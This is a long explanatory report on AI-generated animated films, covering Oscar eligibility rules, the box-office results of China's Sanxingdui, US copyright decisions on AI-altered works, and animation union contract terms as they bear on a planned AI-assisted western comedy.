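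On 23 November the Academy published its list of the 38 films eligible for best animated feature, three more than the previous record (Lang, *Oscars 2027*, 2026). *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was not on the list, and the Academy has not explained why. According to the trade site IndieWire, the Academy's Animation Branch decided that the film did not meet its definition of animation (cited in Cartoon Contender, *2027 Oscars*, 2026).

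Edward Saatchi, who runs Fable, said the company would appeal. In Filmweb's Polish report *Oscar 2027 nie dla YouTubera. Gossip Goblin i jego film zdyskwalifikowani*, Saatchi says that London had already appealed. There was apparently no news of an outcome by early December. Fable has also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay, visual effects and sound, so the decision does not exclude it from the Oscars altogether.

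### "By any human means"

Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026), written before the decision, quotes the definition of an animated film from the rules for the 99th Oscars, which the Academy will present in 2027. In such a film, characters or objects get "the illusion of life by having movement created for them, by any human means". The definition covers only movement, so the committee only has to decide how the characters came to move, even if a person wrote every line and painted every background.

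The film must also run for more than 40 minutes, and animation of its main subjects must fill at least 75% of the running time, not counting the credits. The Academy uses the 75% rule to separate animation from live action with animated characters. *Arthur and the Invisibles*, *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs* all failed to meet it. *Coyote vs. Acme*, which also mixes live action and animation, made this year's list after some early doubts.

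The Academy's animation rules do not mention AI, but its general rules say that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Members should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship. In *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), the Academy added a right to ask for more information about a film's use of AI and its human authorship. It also limited the acting awards to roles that humans demonstrably performed, with their consent, and the writing awards to screenplays by humans.

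The clause that the tools do no harm applies to how members judge the films in front of them, while the definition of animation determines which films reach them in the animation category. A film can therefore lose its place in that category because of its tools, and the Academy can consistently let *Gods Don't Give Gifts* compete for its sound while refusing to call it animation.

The Academy used to define animated films by technique. Its *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) defined an animated film as one whose movement and performances were "created using a frame-by-frame technique". Accepted methods included hand-drawn, computer and stop-motion animation. Motion capture, which records an actor's movements and applies them to a digital character, did not count as an animation technique by itself.

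A generative video model fits the old wording badly. ToonComposer, for example, refines all the frames of a clip together instead of making them one by one. But the same rules accepted computer animation, with its automatic inbetweens. The new wording avoids this argument about technique. It allows methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as they are human, so eligibility now depends mostly on how "human" is interpreted.

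### The Apollo 10½ precedent

Saatchi plans to cite Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½: A Space Age Childhood*, which the Academy's animation committee rejected in July 2022 because of its "extensive use" of live-action footage. The filmmakers had filmed actors and then traced their movements to make drawings, a technique called rotoscoping.

IndieWire's *Richard Linklater’s ‘Apollo 10 ½’ Rejected as Animation by Oscar Committee* (2022) gives the filmmakers' side. Nearly 200 animators worked on the film for almost two years, and none of the live-action footage appears in it. The filmmakers said rotoscoping accounted for less than 20% of the film. Tommy Pallotta, who ran the animation, said the animators traced only the characters' outlines and made the rest themselves, including the settings, light and colours.

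Linklater and Netflix asked for an appeal on 12 September. The committee accepted the film as animation after weeks of protest, which The Austin Chronicle's *Oscars Accepts That Animated Films Are Animated* describes. An Academy spokesperson said it had reviewed background material from the filmmakers, according to GamesRadar+'s *After being rejected by the Academy, Richard Linklater's Apollo 10 ½*. The committee also admitted *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On* and *Eternal Spring*, whose eligibility had also been in doubt. *Apollo 10½* was not nominated, but Pallotta was glad that it counted as animation.

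The committee does change its mind when filmmakers show it how they worked. Linklater argued in his letter to the Academy that animators had drawn the motion and performances frame by frame, and that his film's style was "not a side effect of some hidden software or automatic process". Fable cannot make that argument, so it would have to persuade the committee that choosing references, instructing a model and discarding bad results are human means of creating movement.

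Fable may also be unable to appeal. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) wrote in its general rules for the previous year's awards that "No appeals are permitted". If that still holds, Fable would have to hope for a voluntary review.

### Would The Furry Wild West qualify?

The Academy has not ruled on a hybrid production like Arcana's. Arcana wants to use AI only for movement, whereas in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* AI also generated the characters and settings. That difference would help Arcana with anyone judging the film's creative authorship as a whole, but it may not help much with the definition, which is about movement.

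Arcana could start its case with *Toy Story 5*, which is on this year's list. When animators set the main poses five to ten frames apart, ordinary animation software fills in 80% to 90% of the frames, and no one proposes disqualifying Pixar for that. "Human means" therefore cannot require a person to make every frame. If Arcana's artists drew the lion every ten frames, they would have decided most of what the audience sees him do.

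London argues more broadly that generative AI is "a new form of CGI" (computer-generated imagery). People have used new machines to make films throughout the history of animation. The word "any" is also broad, and a director who rejects nine versions of a shot and keeps the tenth has certainly contributed something to the result.

But this is closer to directing than to animating. Pixar's animators control how a character moves between their poses, whereas a generative model determines that movement itself. An artist who draws the lion twirling the pistol has created the movement, but a director who likes a twirl the model happened to produce has only approved it. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* presumably went through plenty of approval and still failed.

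The number of drawings therefore matters more than the description "human stills, AI movement". Arcana would probably have much the same problem as Fable if it used one still every two seconds, but it would have a good case with one every five to ten frames and animators correcting the results. The Academy has set no threshold between the two, and the committee could reasonably disagree about a film with one still per second.

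A production can also use AI heavily without having it generate the movement, as Google's team mostly did in *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. A feature made that way should satisfy the definition fairly easily. Cartoon Contender gives an older example, Pixar's *Elemental*, which used machine learning to style the appearance of its fire characters. The writer, Nick Spake, argues that banning every film that uses AI would be too simple, and suggests that the Academy needs a dividing line like the 75% rule.

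If the Academy applied the 75% rule to AI, a 90-minute film would need human-made movement for its main characters in at least 67.5 minutes. A model could generate the movement in the other 22.5 minutes, which would allow occasional shots like Google's howling dog. The rule would not suit *The Furry Wild West*, because Arcana would have to pay animators for three quarters of the film.

Filming actors, as Higgsfield did for *Kök Börü*, would base more of the lion's movement on human performance, but it might not settle whether the film counts as animated. Under the 2024 rules, motion capture alone did not make a film animated. The newer phrase "any human means" seems more likely to include an actor's performance, though the committee could still ask how much an animator had done with that performance.

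Filmmakers have to show that their film qualifies for the Oscars, so Arcana would be wise to keep every key drawing, rejected clip and correction. The makers of the *Critterz* short kept a similar log for copyright purposes, which is a separate legal question. For the Oscars, the useful evidence would be a shot in which the finished lion makes a movement that an artist chose.

Arcana could release the film without any of this. But Linklater asked in 2022 whether anyone would finance such a film "if it can't get nominated", and a small production with no distributor needs all the selling points it can find. The film could still enter other categories after a qualifying cinema run. Lavie's script, for example, should meet the requirement for human writing.

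### Sanxingdui: Future Past

Chinese regulators did recognize a fully AI-generated film as animation, though perhaps only by default. Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China's First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reports that the National Film Administration licensed *Sanxingdui* as an animated feature in April because it had no separate category for AI films.

Bona Film Group, the studio behind the hit war film *Operation Red Sea*, produced the film. In the story, people have handed their decisions to algorithms, with disastrous results, and the heroes have to find six ancient relics from the Sanxingdui archaeological site. The crew used video tools from ByteDance and used Bona's own AI tool, Bowen, for the script, so people had less of a part in the writing than on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*.

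Xataka reports that the film cost more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and that nearly a hundred people worked on it for two years. They generated over 1.2 million base images for the AI to work from, or about eight for each of the 144,000 frames in a 100-minute film. Even with inexpensive image generation, the crew still had a lot of material to sort through.

The cost and crew figures are hard to reconcile. A hundred people working full time for two years would make 200 person-years, and 10 million yuan would pay only 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) for each of those years, with nothing left for computing. Either most of the crew worked on the film only briefly, or it cost a good deal more. According to *Κίνα*, a Greek news article from Enikos, the Guardian reported a cost in the tens of millions, which would be more consistent with the crew size.

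The film opened on 23 October with more than 10,000 screenings. City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* gives first-day figures from Maoyan, a Chinese ticketing company that tracks the box office. The film had 2.8% of all screenings in China, but only 1.1% of the seats at those screenings were filled. That is roughly one person per screening, or about 10,000 people in all.

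After four days the film had taken just over 1.18 million yuan ($180,000). After three weeks the total was around 1.8 million yuan, according to Xataka. Even if the film cost only 10 million yuan, that is less than a fifth of its budget, before deducting the cinemas' share.

### Why so few people came

Many people who saw *Sanxingdui* thought it was bad. Users of Douban, a Chinese film-rating site, praised its visuals and music but complained that the characters' appearance kept changing, their lips did not match the words, and the story was disjointed. The Guardian reported that characters ran with an unnaturally smooth, mechanical gait. Excélsior's *La primera película china hecha totalmente con IA fracasa en taquilla*, a Mexican report, also lists complaints about objects that moved without convincing physics and faces that froze when characters should have shown emotion.

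None of this can fully explain the poor first day, because hardly anyone had seen the film by then. Advance ticket sales were also tiny, at around $10,000 according to Excélsior. Trailers may have put some people off, but most potential viewers must have decided against it for other reasons. The bad reviews better explain why the film never recovered.

One likely reason is that people can watch AI animation on their phones for free. Wang Xing, who handles publicity for a Chongqing cinema chain, thought this made them reluctant to buy tickets. Xataka reports that about 470 AI-made series come out in China every day. Wang also pointed out that the film opened in a quiet period and cinemas had not expected much. Liu Haibo, a professor at the Shanghai Film Academy, blamed the lack of stars and a title with little commercial appeal, and thought AI on the big screen excited film technologists more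 than ordinary viewers.

All these explanations are plausible, and one release is not enough to tell which of them mattered. An obscure archaeological thriller with no stars might have failed even if people had animated every frame. To find out how much the AI label hurt, someone would need to show the same film to similar audiences with different descriptions of how it was made.

Only some of these explanations would apply to *The Furry Wild West*. Arcana's artists can use their drawings to keep the lion looking the same, though a model could still change details between them. Lavie is writing the script himself, and a producer with Feig's experience may be able to attract well-known voices. The stiff running and frozen faces are more worrying because Arcana plans to leave movement and acting to a model, and a comic lion's running has to be funny even if it isn't realistic.

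*Niu Lai*, another Chinese animated film of 2026, did far better with much worse technology. Xin Yumeng and his mother, Sun Lifang, spent five years making it at home, and it was so crude that people online called it "worse than AI".

| | *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | *Niu Lai* |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Nearly 100 people at a large studio | A mother and son |
| Time | Two years | Five years |
| Cost | More than 10 million yuan | Less than 100,000 yuan |
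| Early takings | 1.18 million yuan in four days | 7,169 yuan in nine days |
| Later takings | About 1.8 million yuan after three weeks | 64.3 million yuan |

City News Service concludes that viewers will forgive an imperfect film when they care about the people who made it. That may be true, but *Niu Lai* sold only 236 tickets in its first nine days, so being handmade wasn't enough to attract an audience. The film became famous because people mocked it, and then they heard about the mother who spent five years helping her son finish it. Arcana can hardly plan for that. It can tell audiences about its artists, but calling a film "human-designed" is a much weaker attraction than the story of the mother and son.

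Investors remain interested in AI films despite the failure. Bona's shares jumped when it announced the release date and fell sharply after the opening, but the company is continuing with a second AI film. A script developer in Beijing told The Guardian that most of her offers in recent months had been for AI films, because Chinese investors believe they are the future. Financing can continue for a while even when audience demand is weak, especially if the films are cheap.

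The January release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* may be a better test of whether people will pay to see AI-generated images. London already has a following, and ČT24 reports that the trailer has had more than 2.5 million views on YouTube. But watching a trailer is free, and his fans are people who chose to follow an AI filmmaker.

Neither film can show whether parents would take their children to an AI-animated comedy. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is rated R in the United States, so under-17s need an adult with them, and Bona aimed *Sanxingdui* at archaeology enthusiasts and young science-fiction fans. Small children probably care less than adults about how a film was animated, but their parents buy the tickets. Those parents may have views about AI, or may just want to know whether the film is good.

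Arcana would need to sell a lot of tickets. If a ticket costs $10 and cinemas keep half, a $10 million film has to sell two million tickets to earn back its production cost, not counting advertising. If *Sanxingdui*'s tickets averaged about 30 yuan, as *Niu Lai*'s did early on, it sold roughly 60,000 in three weeks. Arcana could instead sell its film to a streaming service, but it has not announced a buyer of any kind.

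## Rose Enigma: copyright in human drawings altered by AI

A distributor or streaming service that bought *The Furry Wild West* would mainly pay for exclusivity. If Arcana owns the copyright, it can sell one company the American cinema rights, another the streaming rights and a third the right to make lion toys, and each can stop anyone else from doing the same. Brooks (2026) warns in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that a business whose AI material has no copyright may be unable to stop competitors from copying that material, may struggle to enforce its licences, and may be worth less to investors.

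In the United States, copyright begins automatically when a person puts an original work into lasting form, but American owners need to register it with the US Copyright Office before they can enforce it in court. Applicants have to disclose any substantial AI-generated material and give up their claim to it. (Whether AI companies may train their models on other people's films is a separate legal question.)

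The Office's decision on *Rose Enigma*, a single picture from 2023, is a useful guide to Arcana's plan because the artist started with a hand drawing and used an AI model to alter it.

### A drawing inside a generated picture

The artist, Kris Kashtanova, had already tried to register a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose images came from Midjourney. In February 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the arrangement of words and pictures, but not of the pictures. A month later Kashtanova applied again, this time with a picture that contained human drawing.

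*Rose Enigma* began as a pen drawing of a mask-like face with roses growing from it. Kashtanova gave the image model Stable Diffusion the drawing and a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. According to the Center for Art Law (2023), the artist also used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective. Hu (2023) reported in *Artist Seeks Copyright Of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing* that Kashtanova's lawyers called the model an "assisting instrument". The head of the Copyright Office had used the same phrase in 1965 to describe computers that merely help a human author.

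The Office agreed only in part, limiting the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" in the finished picture and separable from the model's work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) lists the parts of the drawing that were still visible: the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova gave up any claim to what the model had added, such as the realistic depth of the lips and roses and the lighting and shadows behind them. Copying the layout of the face and flowers could therefore infringe the copyright, but copying only the lighting would not.

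The Office refused to register *Suryast*, which Ankit Sahni made from his photograph of a sunset over a building. He had an AI program repaint the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office accepted that Sahni was the author of the photograph, but found that the program had produced the expressive elements of the new image. It later explained that the photograph, unlike the drawing in *Rose Enigma*, was not clearly visible in the output.

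So a person must supply the starting picture, and their work must still be recognizable after the AI alters it. Keeping the lion's appearance consistent from frame to frame would help Arcana legally as well as artistically.

### Why prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office treats a prompt as an instruction, and copyright doesn't protect instructions or ideas, only the particular way a person expresses them. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), one of the cases the office relies on, a producer had asked an animator for changes to an animated clip and made suggestions. The court held that the producer was not the author because he had not materially limited the animator's choices.

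When people animate a film, the studio rarely ends up without rights to the movement, because it can employ the animators or buy the rights from them. An AI model has no rights for the studio to buy, so if the director's notes don't amount to authorship either, the movement may have no owner.

To show how much a prompt leaves open, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, with "highly detailed wood". The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini also generated details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the second time.

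In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't strengthen a copyright claim, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and copyright doesn't reward effort alone. Choosing the best result doesn't help either. The makers of *La triste figura* picked each shot from several clips, but that would not give them authorship of Don Quixote's movements.

A person who creatively chooses and arranges many pieces can have copyright in the arrangement, even if AI made every piece. Mondaq describes a registration for an image that an applicant named Keirsey had assembled from AI-generated elements. The Office excluded the elements themselves from the claim. Two or three pieces are usually too few, but an edited film has hundreds of shots. The Office says that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can have copyright as a whole, even though the effects and backgrounds have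 none separately.

Corrections to AI output can also support a copyright claim. The Copyright Office thinks tools that regenerate a chosen area of a picture may give a person enough control over where things go, depending on the case. Google's researchers worked this way when they marked where Ada's hair needed to be thicker. One added tuft is probably too trivial for copyright, but an artist who reworked the lion's face throughout a scene would have a much better claim.

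### The case for treating direction as authorship

Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person should count as the author of an output if their prompts are so specific that it reflects their original conception. The Motion Picture Association, the trade group for the big American studios, objected to any rule that prompts could never be enough for authorship, because future prompts may be far more detailed.

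Photography is a good precedent for this view. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph, although a machine had produced the image, because the photographer had posed the sitter, arranged the costume and brought out the expression he wanted. A director who specifies the lion's pose, mood and lighting seems to do something similar. Supporters of AI authorship also mention Jackson Pollock, who could not control exactly where his paint landed.

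The U.S. Copyright Office replies that an author can leave some things to chance but must control the expression. Pollock chose the colours and the number of layers, and placed the paint with movements of his own body. A nature photographer chooses the angle and exposure even if the animal arrives unexpectedly. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, compares the prompter to someone who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one that somebody else painted. The visitor had the idea and chose the picture but didn't make it.

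That reply is convincing for a prompt like "the lion draws his pistol wearily", which thousands of different performances would satisfy, but less so when an artist has drawn the wind-up, the draw and the overshoot and assigned each drawing to an exact frame. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man told a printer in detail how to rescale and relabel some maps. The court treated him as the author because the printer carried out his instructions without changing the substance of his work. The Office accepts that AI could one day carry out instructions just as mechanically. Filling a gap of a few frames between precise drawings is arguably close to that already.

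The Office also based its conclusion on the tools available in January 2025, and said this could change if tools gave users more control. Kleverov, the director of *Critterz*, now needs far fewer attempts at a shot than he did in 2024, but this doesn't prove that he has more control over the details. The newer models may just be better at producing shots a director will like, in which case the models still determine the details.

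### What the courts have decided

American courts have settled only the easiest case. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. He neither prompted the system nor edited the picture, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Denies Cert In AI Authorship Case*. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, because US copyright law requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

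The appeals court did not decide whether Thaler himself, as the system's maker and user, could be the author. He had not raised that argument in time, according to the passage quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on a film that many people worked on.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is more relevant. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop and won a prize with it at the Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office offered to register his edits if he gave up his claim to the Midjourney image. He refused, and sued in September 2024. The case was still pending on 25 November 2026, when Myers (2026) discussed it in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*. Both sides had asked the judge to rule without a trial.

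Even a decision in that case might not settle how much direction is enough. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the judge should defer to the Office's decision unless it was arbitrary or unlawful, and that the Office could not register Allen's edits once he had refused to limit his claim. A judge who accepted these arguments could rule against Allen without saying much about what a future artist would need to do.

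Sahni sued over *Suryast* in May 2026. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the Office promises to judge each case individually but in practice refuses to protect anything expressive that AI has touched. Also in May, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, told senators that it had registered more than 7,000 claims for works containing AI material, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This doesn't really refute the critics' complaint, because the applicants had given up their claims to the AI-generated parts, but it does show that a work can be registered even if AI was used to make it.

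Allen's and Sahni's cases are about still pictures, so neither will directly settle who owns generated movement. National Law Review's *OUTPUT v. INPUT* found no federal decision by 12 August 2026 that set a different rule for AI-generated text, music or screenplays, and notes that the Office asks which parts a human created in every medium. The same test should apply to video claims.

### One shot of the lion

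No court or agency has ruled on *The Furry Wild West*, so this analysis is based on the Copyright Office's approach. Suppose the lion faces his rival in a shot of 49 frames, about two seconds. An artist draws the first frame, with the lion's paw beside his holster, and the last, with his pistol levelled. The model generates the 47 frames between them.

| Part of the shot | Who makes it | Copyright in the US | Reason |
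|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Lavie | Likely | A person wrote the words, though anyone may use the idea of a gunfight |
| Lion's design | Artists | Likely | It is original human drawing |
| Two key drawings | Artists | Likely | They are complete human pictures |
| Lion's appearance in the 47 frames | Artists, then the model | Likely where the design is clearly visible | The drawing survives, as in *Rose Enigma* |
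| Movement and new details in the 47 frames | Model | Absent with two drawings, doubtful with many | The model chooses how he draws the pistol |
| Edited sequence | Editors | Likely, but narrow | People select and arrange the shots |

Copyright in the 47 generated frames is difficult to claim because the *Rose Enigma* registration covers only "unaltered" human work, and the model has to redraw the lion's arm in every frame. Arcana would probably be safer relying on the separate copyright in the original designs, because anyone who copied a generated frame would normally copy the artists' lion too.

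The movement is more exposed to copying. If the model makes the lion twirl the pistol on a claw, a rival might use that clip to guide its own model and give a tiger exactly the same twirl, without taking any drawing, dialogue or music. In a hand-animated film, the studio could at least argue that its animator created the twirl. Arcana could argue something similar if an artist had drawn the twirl's main poses, which might also help the film meet the Academy's test of human-made movement.

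Copyright in the human parts should still cover most of what a distributor needs. A pirate who uploaded the whole film would be copying the script, designs and editing, and a toymaker who sold an unauthorised lion would be copying the design. Copyright in the editing alone would give much weaker protection. National Law Review calls this kind of copyright "thin", because others can still use the AI-generated pieces in a different arrangement.

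This gives Arcana's plan a commercial advantage over a fully AI-generated film. If a model designed the hero from a prompt, the producers might be unable to stop other companies from selling toys of him, even if they owned the script and the edited film. The toy rights alone could justify paying artists to design the lion.

Arcana has only optioned Lavie's script, so it would still need to buy the film rights. It would also need written copyright transfers from any artists it doesn't employ. It should register the drawings separately and disclose what the model made. National Law Review's *Who Owns AI-Generated Content?* (2026) advises businesses to record the human work as they go.

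### Outside the United States

A family film needs foreign sales, and other countries may treat the generated frames differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a Stable Diffusion image because its maker had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. The ruling is close to the position Allen is arguing for, but it does not bind other Chinese courts. British law protects some computer-generated works for 50 years even if they have no human author. The rights go to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work, but it is unclear how these rules apply to generative AI.

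A Munich court recently refused to protect some AI images it considered too generic, but did not rule out protecting work with substantial human input, according to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*. The closest example is the AI-generated film *AI Suro's Wife*. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a report that South Korea registered it in December 2023 on the basis of its human editing.

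France plans to use public money to protect human authorship. In 2026 its culture minister said that the CNC film agency would soon change its rules to stop supporting works without an author and, for dubbing, to support only human performances. The minister said the aim was to stop AI from replacing creators, not to ban it from films. The CNC has an annual budget of more than €800 million, so producers will have a strong reason to comply.

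*The Furry Wild West* has a human writer and human designers, so it might not count as a work without an author, depending on how the CNC defines an author. If a human script is enough, the rule would exclude very few films and do little for animators. If the CNC also considers who created the characters' performances, Arcana would have to explain what its artists decided about the movement between the stills. As an American production, the film may never qualify for French support anyway.

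## The Animation Guild's contract and the jobs in the animation stage

Copyright gives a producer one reason to keep animators, since a movement is easier to protect if a person drew it. The union contract for Hollywood's animators sets some conditions when a studio brings in generative AI, but it doesn't require the studio to keep anyone animating.

### Whose work the model would do

Arcana's plan would affect animators most, because a model would determine much of how the lion moves, which is normally their job. If the film looks hand-drawn, inbetweeners and cleanup artists would lose work too. If it looks computer-animated and the model generates finished frames, the film may need no riggers and fewer lighting artists and compositors. Some of these people might find other jobs on the film, drawing extra stills or repairing bad frames.

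Moving work from animators to storyboard artists would not in itself save money. Disney's contract, published by The Animation Guild (2026), sets the same minimum rate for both, and for modellers, compositors and lighting artists. The rate has been $64.93 an hour, or about $2,600 for a 40-hour week, since 1 November 2026. At union rates, Arcana would save money only if the crew as a whole worked fewer hours.

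Much of this work already happens outside the United States. Illumination animates its *Minions* films in Paris, and American television producers have long sent animation to South Korea and Canada. The Animation Guild's *DreamWorks Animation's Proposal to International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees* (2026), a contract for production staff, applies only to people who work in Los Angeles County or whom the company employs there. The American figures would not include an inbetweener in Seoul who lost her job to a model.

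### What a studio has to do before using AI

The Guild's master agreement with the big studios runs from August 2024 to July 2027. Members ratified it in December 2024 with 76.1% of the valid votes, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024). Disney and Sony have separate contracts, whose AI clauses are almost identical and match press accounts of the master agreement on the main points.

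If a studio with such a contract wants a model to animate the lion's draw, it must give advance written notice to any animator who might have to use generative AI. She can ask for a consultation and propose an alternative, such as animating the shot by hand, but only if the schedule leaves time. The studio can then refuse and require her to use the model. She keeps her union pay and her right to a credit, even if she only writes prompts, and the studio must normally defend her if someone sues over the output.

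Under the contract, the studio may not make an employee supply prompts in a way that displaces a colleague. This rule could matter for a method like Arcana's, in which artists' drawings guide the model. But the contract doesn't define a prompt, so it is unclear whether a key drawing would count as one.

If the studio breaks these rules, the union can take it to arbitration. The arbitrator cannot prohibit or restrict the AI system but can award other remedies. Twice a year, the union can also meet with the studio to ask which AI tools it plans to use and how they affect jobs, including entry-level hiring. Up to eight representatives can attend, and they must sign confidentiality agreements.

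A studio that permanently replaces animators with new technology may owe them retraining or money. The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026), which sets out Sony's terms, gives the company an "unrestricted right" to make technological changes. The company must try to retrain a displaced worker who qualifies for another available job. Otherwise it pays one week's wages after one or two qualifying years, three weeks' after five to nine, and five weeks' after ten or eleven. A year normally qualifies only if the person worked at least 200 days for that employer, so animators who move from studio to studio benefit least, and a new company that has never employed animators has none to compensate.

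### What the union did not get

The Guild also wanted limits on subcontracting, and some of its negotiators wanted much stronger terms on AI. Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* and sat on the negotiating committee, complained that the union had not won minimum crew sizes. "Studios can force you to use AI," he wrote, in a post quoted by TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*. Members also cannot keep their work out of AI training, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*.

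Minimum crew sizes would have mattered most. Notice and consultation help employed animators, but a studio can follow both rules and still hire three animators for its next film instead of thirty.

The Guild's board replied that more than 90% of the negotiating team supported the deal, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The board argued that the studios would never have accepted a ban on generative AI, and that a ban would have sent work to non-union companies. The risk of losing work is serious in an industry that already sends so much animation abroad. It is a weaker argument against minimum crew sizes, though a costly enough minimum could also send work elsewhere. Members had other reasons to vote yes, including pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over the three years, which Cartoon Brew lists among the gains.

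### The 2027 talks

The master agreement expires on 31 July 2027 and Disney's contract three months later. Sony's lasts until September 2028. Arcana's film was still in development in August 2026, so the crew could well do most of the work after the master agreement has changed.

By early December the Guild had apparently not published detailed demands for the talks, but its president, Danny Lin, had set out a general aim in the spring. *See You at the Union Hall!* (Lin, 2026) calls for an industry that puts workers before shareholders and "values craft over content". Lin had lost her job as a story artist on a feature the previous summer and had applied for work outside entertainment. The Guild has also pressed Disney to explain how it would use animators' past work under its OpenAI deal, which collapsed when Sora closed. Cartoon Brew reports that the Guild saw risks for families watching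 the results as well as for its members.

The directors' union told members that its new agreement renews a rule that a person must do the director's work, and gives directors control over AI-generated footage (DGA, 2026). The animators could ask for a similar rule, which would directly challenge Arcana's method. It would be much harder to win, because replacing a department saves a studio far more than replacing one director.

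The Guild can gain leverage by organising more workplaces. In late December 2025, remote workers at DreamWorks, production staff at Netflix Animation and the crew of *Ted* voted to unionise, according to Cartoon Brew.

It is not publicly known whether Arcana or *The Furry Wild West* comes under any Guild contract. The Animation Guild's *Contracts &amp; Wages* page lists employers with separate agreements, and Arcana is not among them, but the page doesn't list the companies that have signed the master agreement. Arcana's contract for *Echo Hunter* was with the actors' union, so it doesn't show whether Arcana has signed with the Guild. If Arcana hasn't, none of these rules on notice, consultation or displacement pay applies to its artists.

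### The actor who voices the lion

The lion's voice may be better protected than his movement. In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA members ratified a four-year studio contract that deals with "synthetic performers", which are wholly AI-generated and not copies of a particular person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* takes these details from the union's summary.

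In SAG-AFTRA's new contract, producers agreed to use human actors "overwhelmingly", and the union can negotiate over any planned synthetic performer. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* explains that a producer must show that the synthetic performer would add significant value over both a union actor and a digital replica of one. The contract doesn't define significant value, so producers can argue about what qualifies. But they still have to justify using a synthetic performer, whereas a studio that wants AI to animate a character only has to give notice and listen.

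A cartoon lion is a less obvious case than an artificial human, but SAG-AFTRA's earlier contract for television animation addresses it more directly. SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that the contract requires a producer who generates any synthetic voice, even for a nonhuman character, to notify the union and bargain over payment. SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024) adds that a producer needs an actor's consent to use the actor's name in a prompt for such a voice.

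The Disney and Sony contracts give animators a similar right over their own faces and voices. A studio can't scan either for use in a film without the animator's consent, and can't make consent a condition of employment. The AI clauses contain no such rule for the way an animator draws or moves a character, so they give her no right to refuse when a studio wants to copy the lion's walk.

### A forecast from 2024

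CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) is the best-known forecast of AI's effect on these jobs. The consultancy surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Animation Guild and other groups with reason to worry about AI commissioned the work.

Almost two-thirds of those surveyed expected generative AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their own division within three years. CVL combined such expectations with earlier research on which tasks AI could do, and forecast that AI would "disrupt" 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Film, television and animation accounted for 118,500 of them, or 21.4% of that industry's jobs. CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate enough of its tasks, so it did not forecast that 118,500 people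 would lose their jobs. The figure also leaves out freelancers, who are common in animation.

Only about 15% of the executives surveyed expected AI to displace animators, the same share as for storyboard artists, compared with about a third for 3D modellers and a quarter for compositors. That was reasonable at the time, when image generators were already good and video generators were not; the survey closed about two months before OpenAI first showed Sora. The executives did not distinguish between animators and storyboard artists, but Arcana now proposes to keep the storyboard artists and automate the movement.

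Three quarters of those surveyed said generative AI had already supported cutting, reducing or consolidating jobs in their division. Yet only 25% of the businesses had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or in the early stages. Some staff may have used AI without a formal programme, but it seems more likely that many executives were describing plans or tiny changes. This mismatch should make readers cautious about the survey's other results.

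### What has happened to jobs since

According to Duke University, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. Neither figure separates animators from other film workers.

A loss of that size doesn't prove that CVL was right, or even too cautious, because CVL forecast changes to tasks across the country, while these figures count jobs lost for any reason. October 2022 was also before ChatGPT came out, and long before a video model could animate a usable shot. Strikes stopped much of Hollywood's production in 2023, and CVL noted that American commissioning that year fell below its level during the pandemic shutdown.

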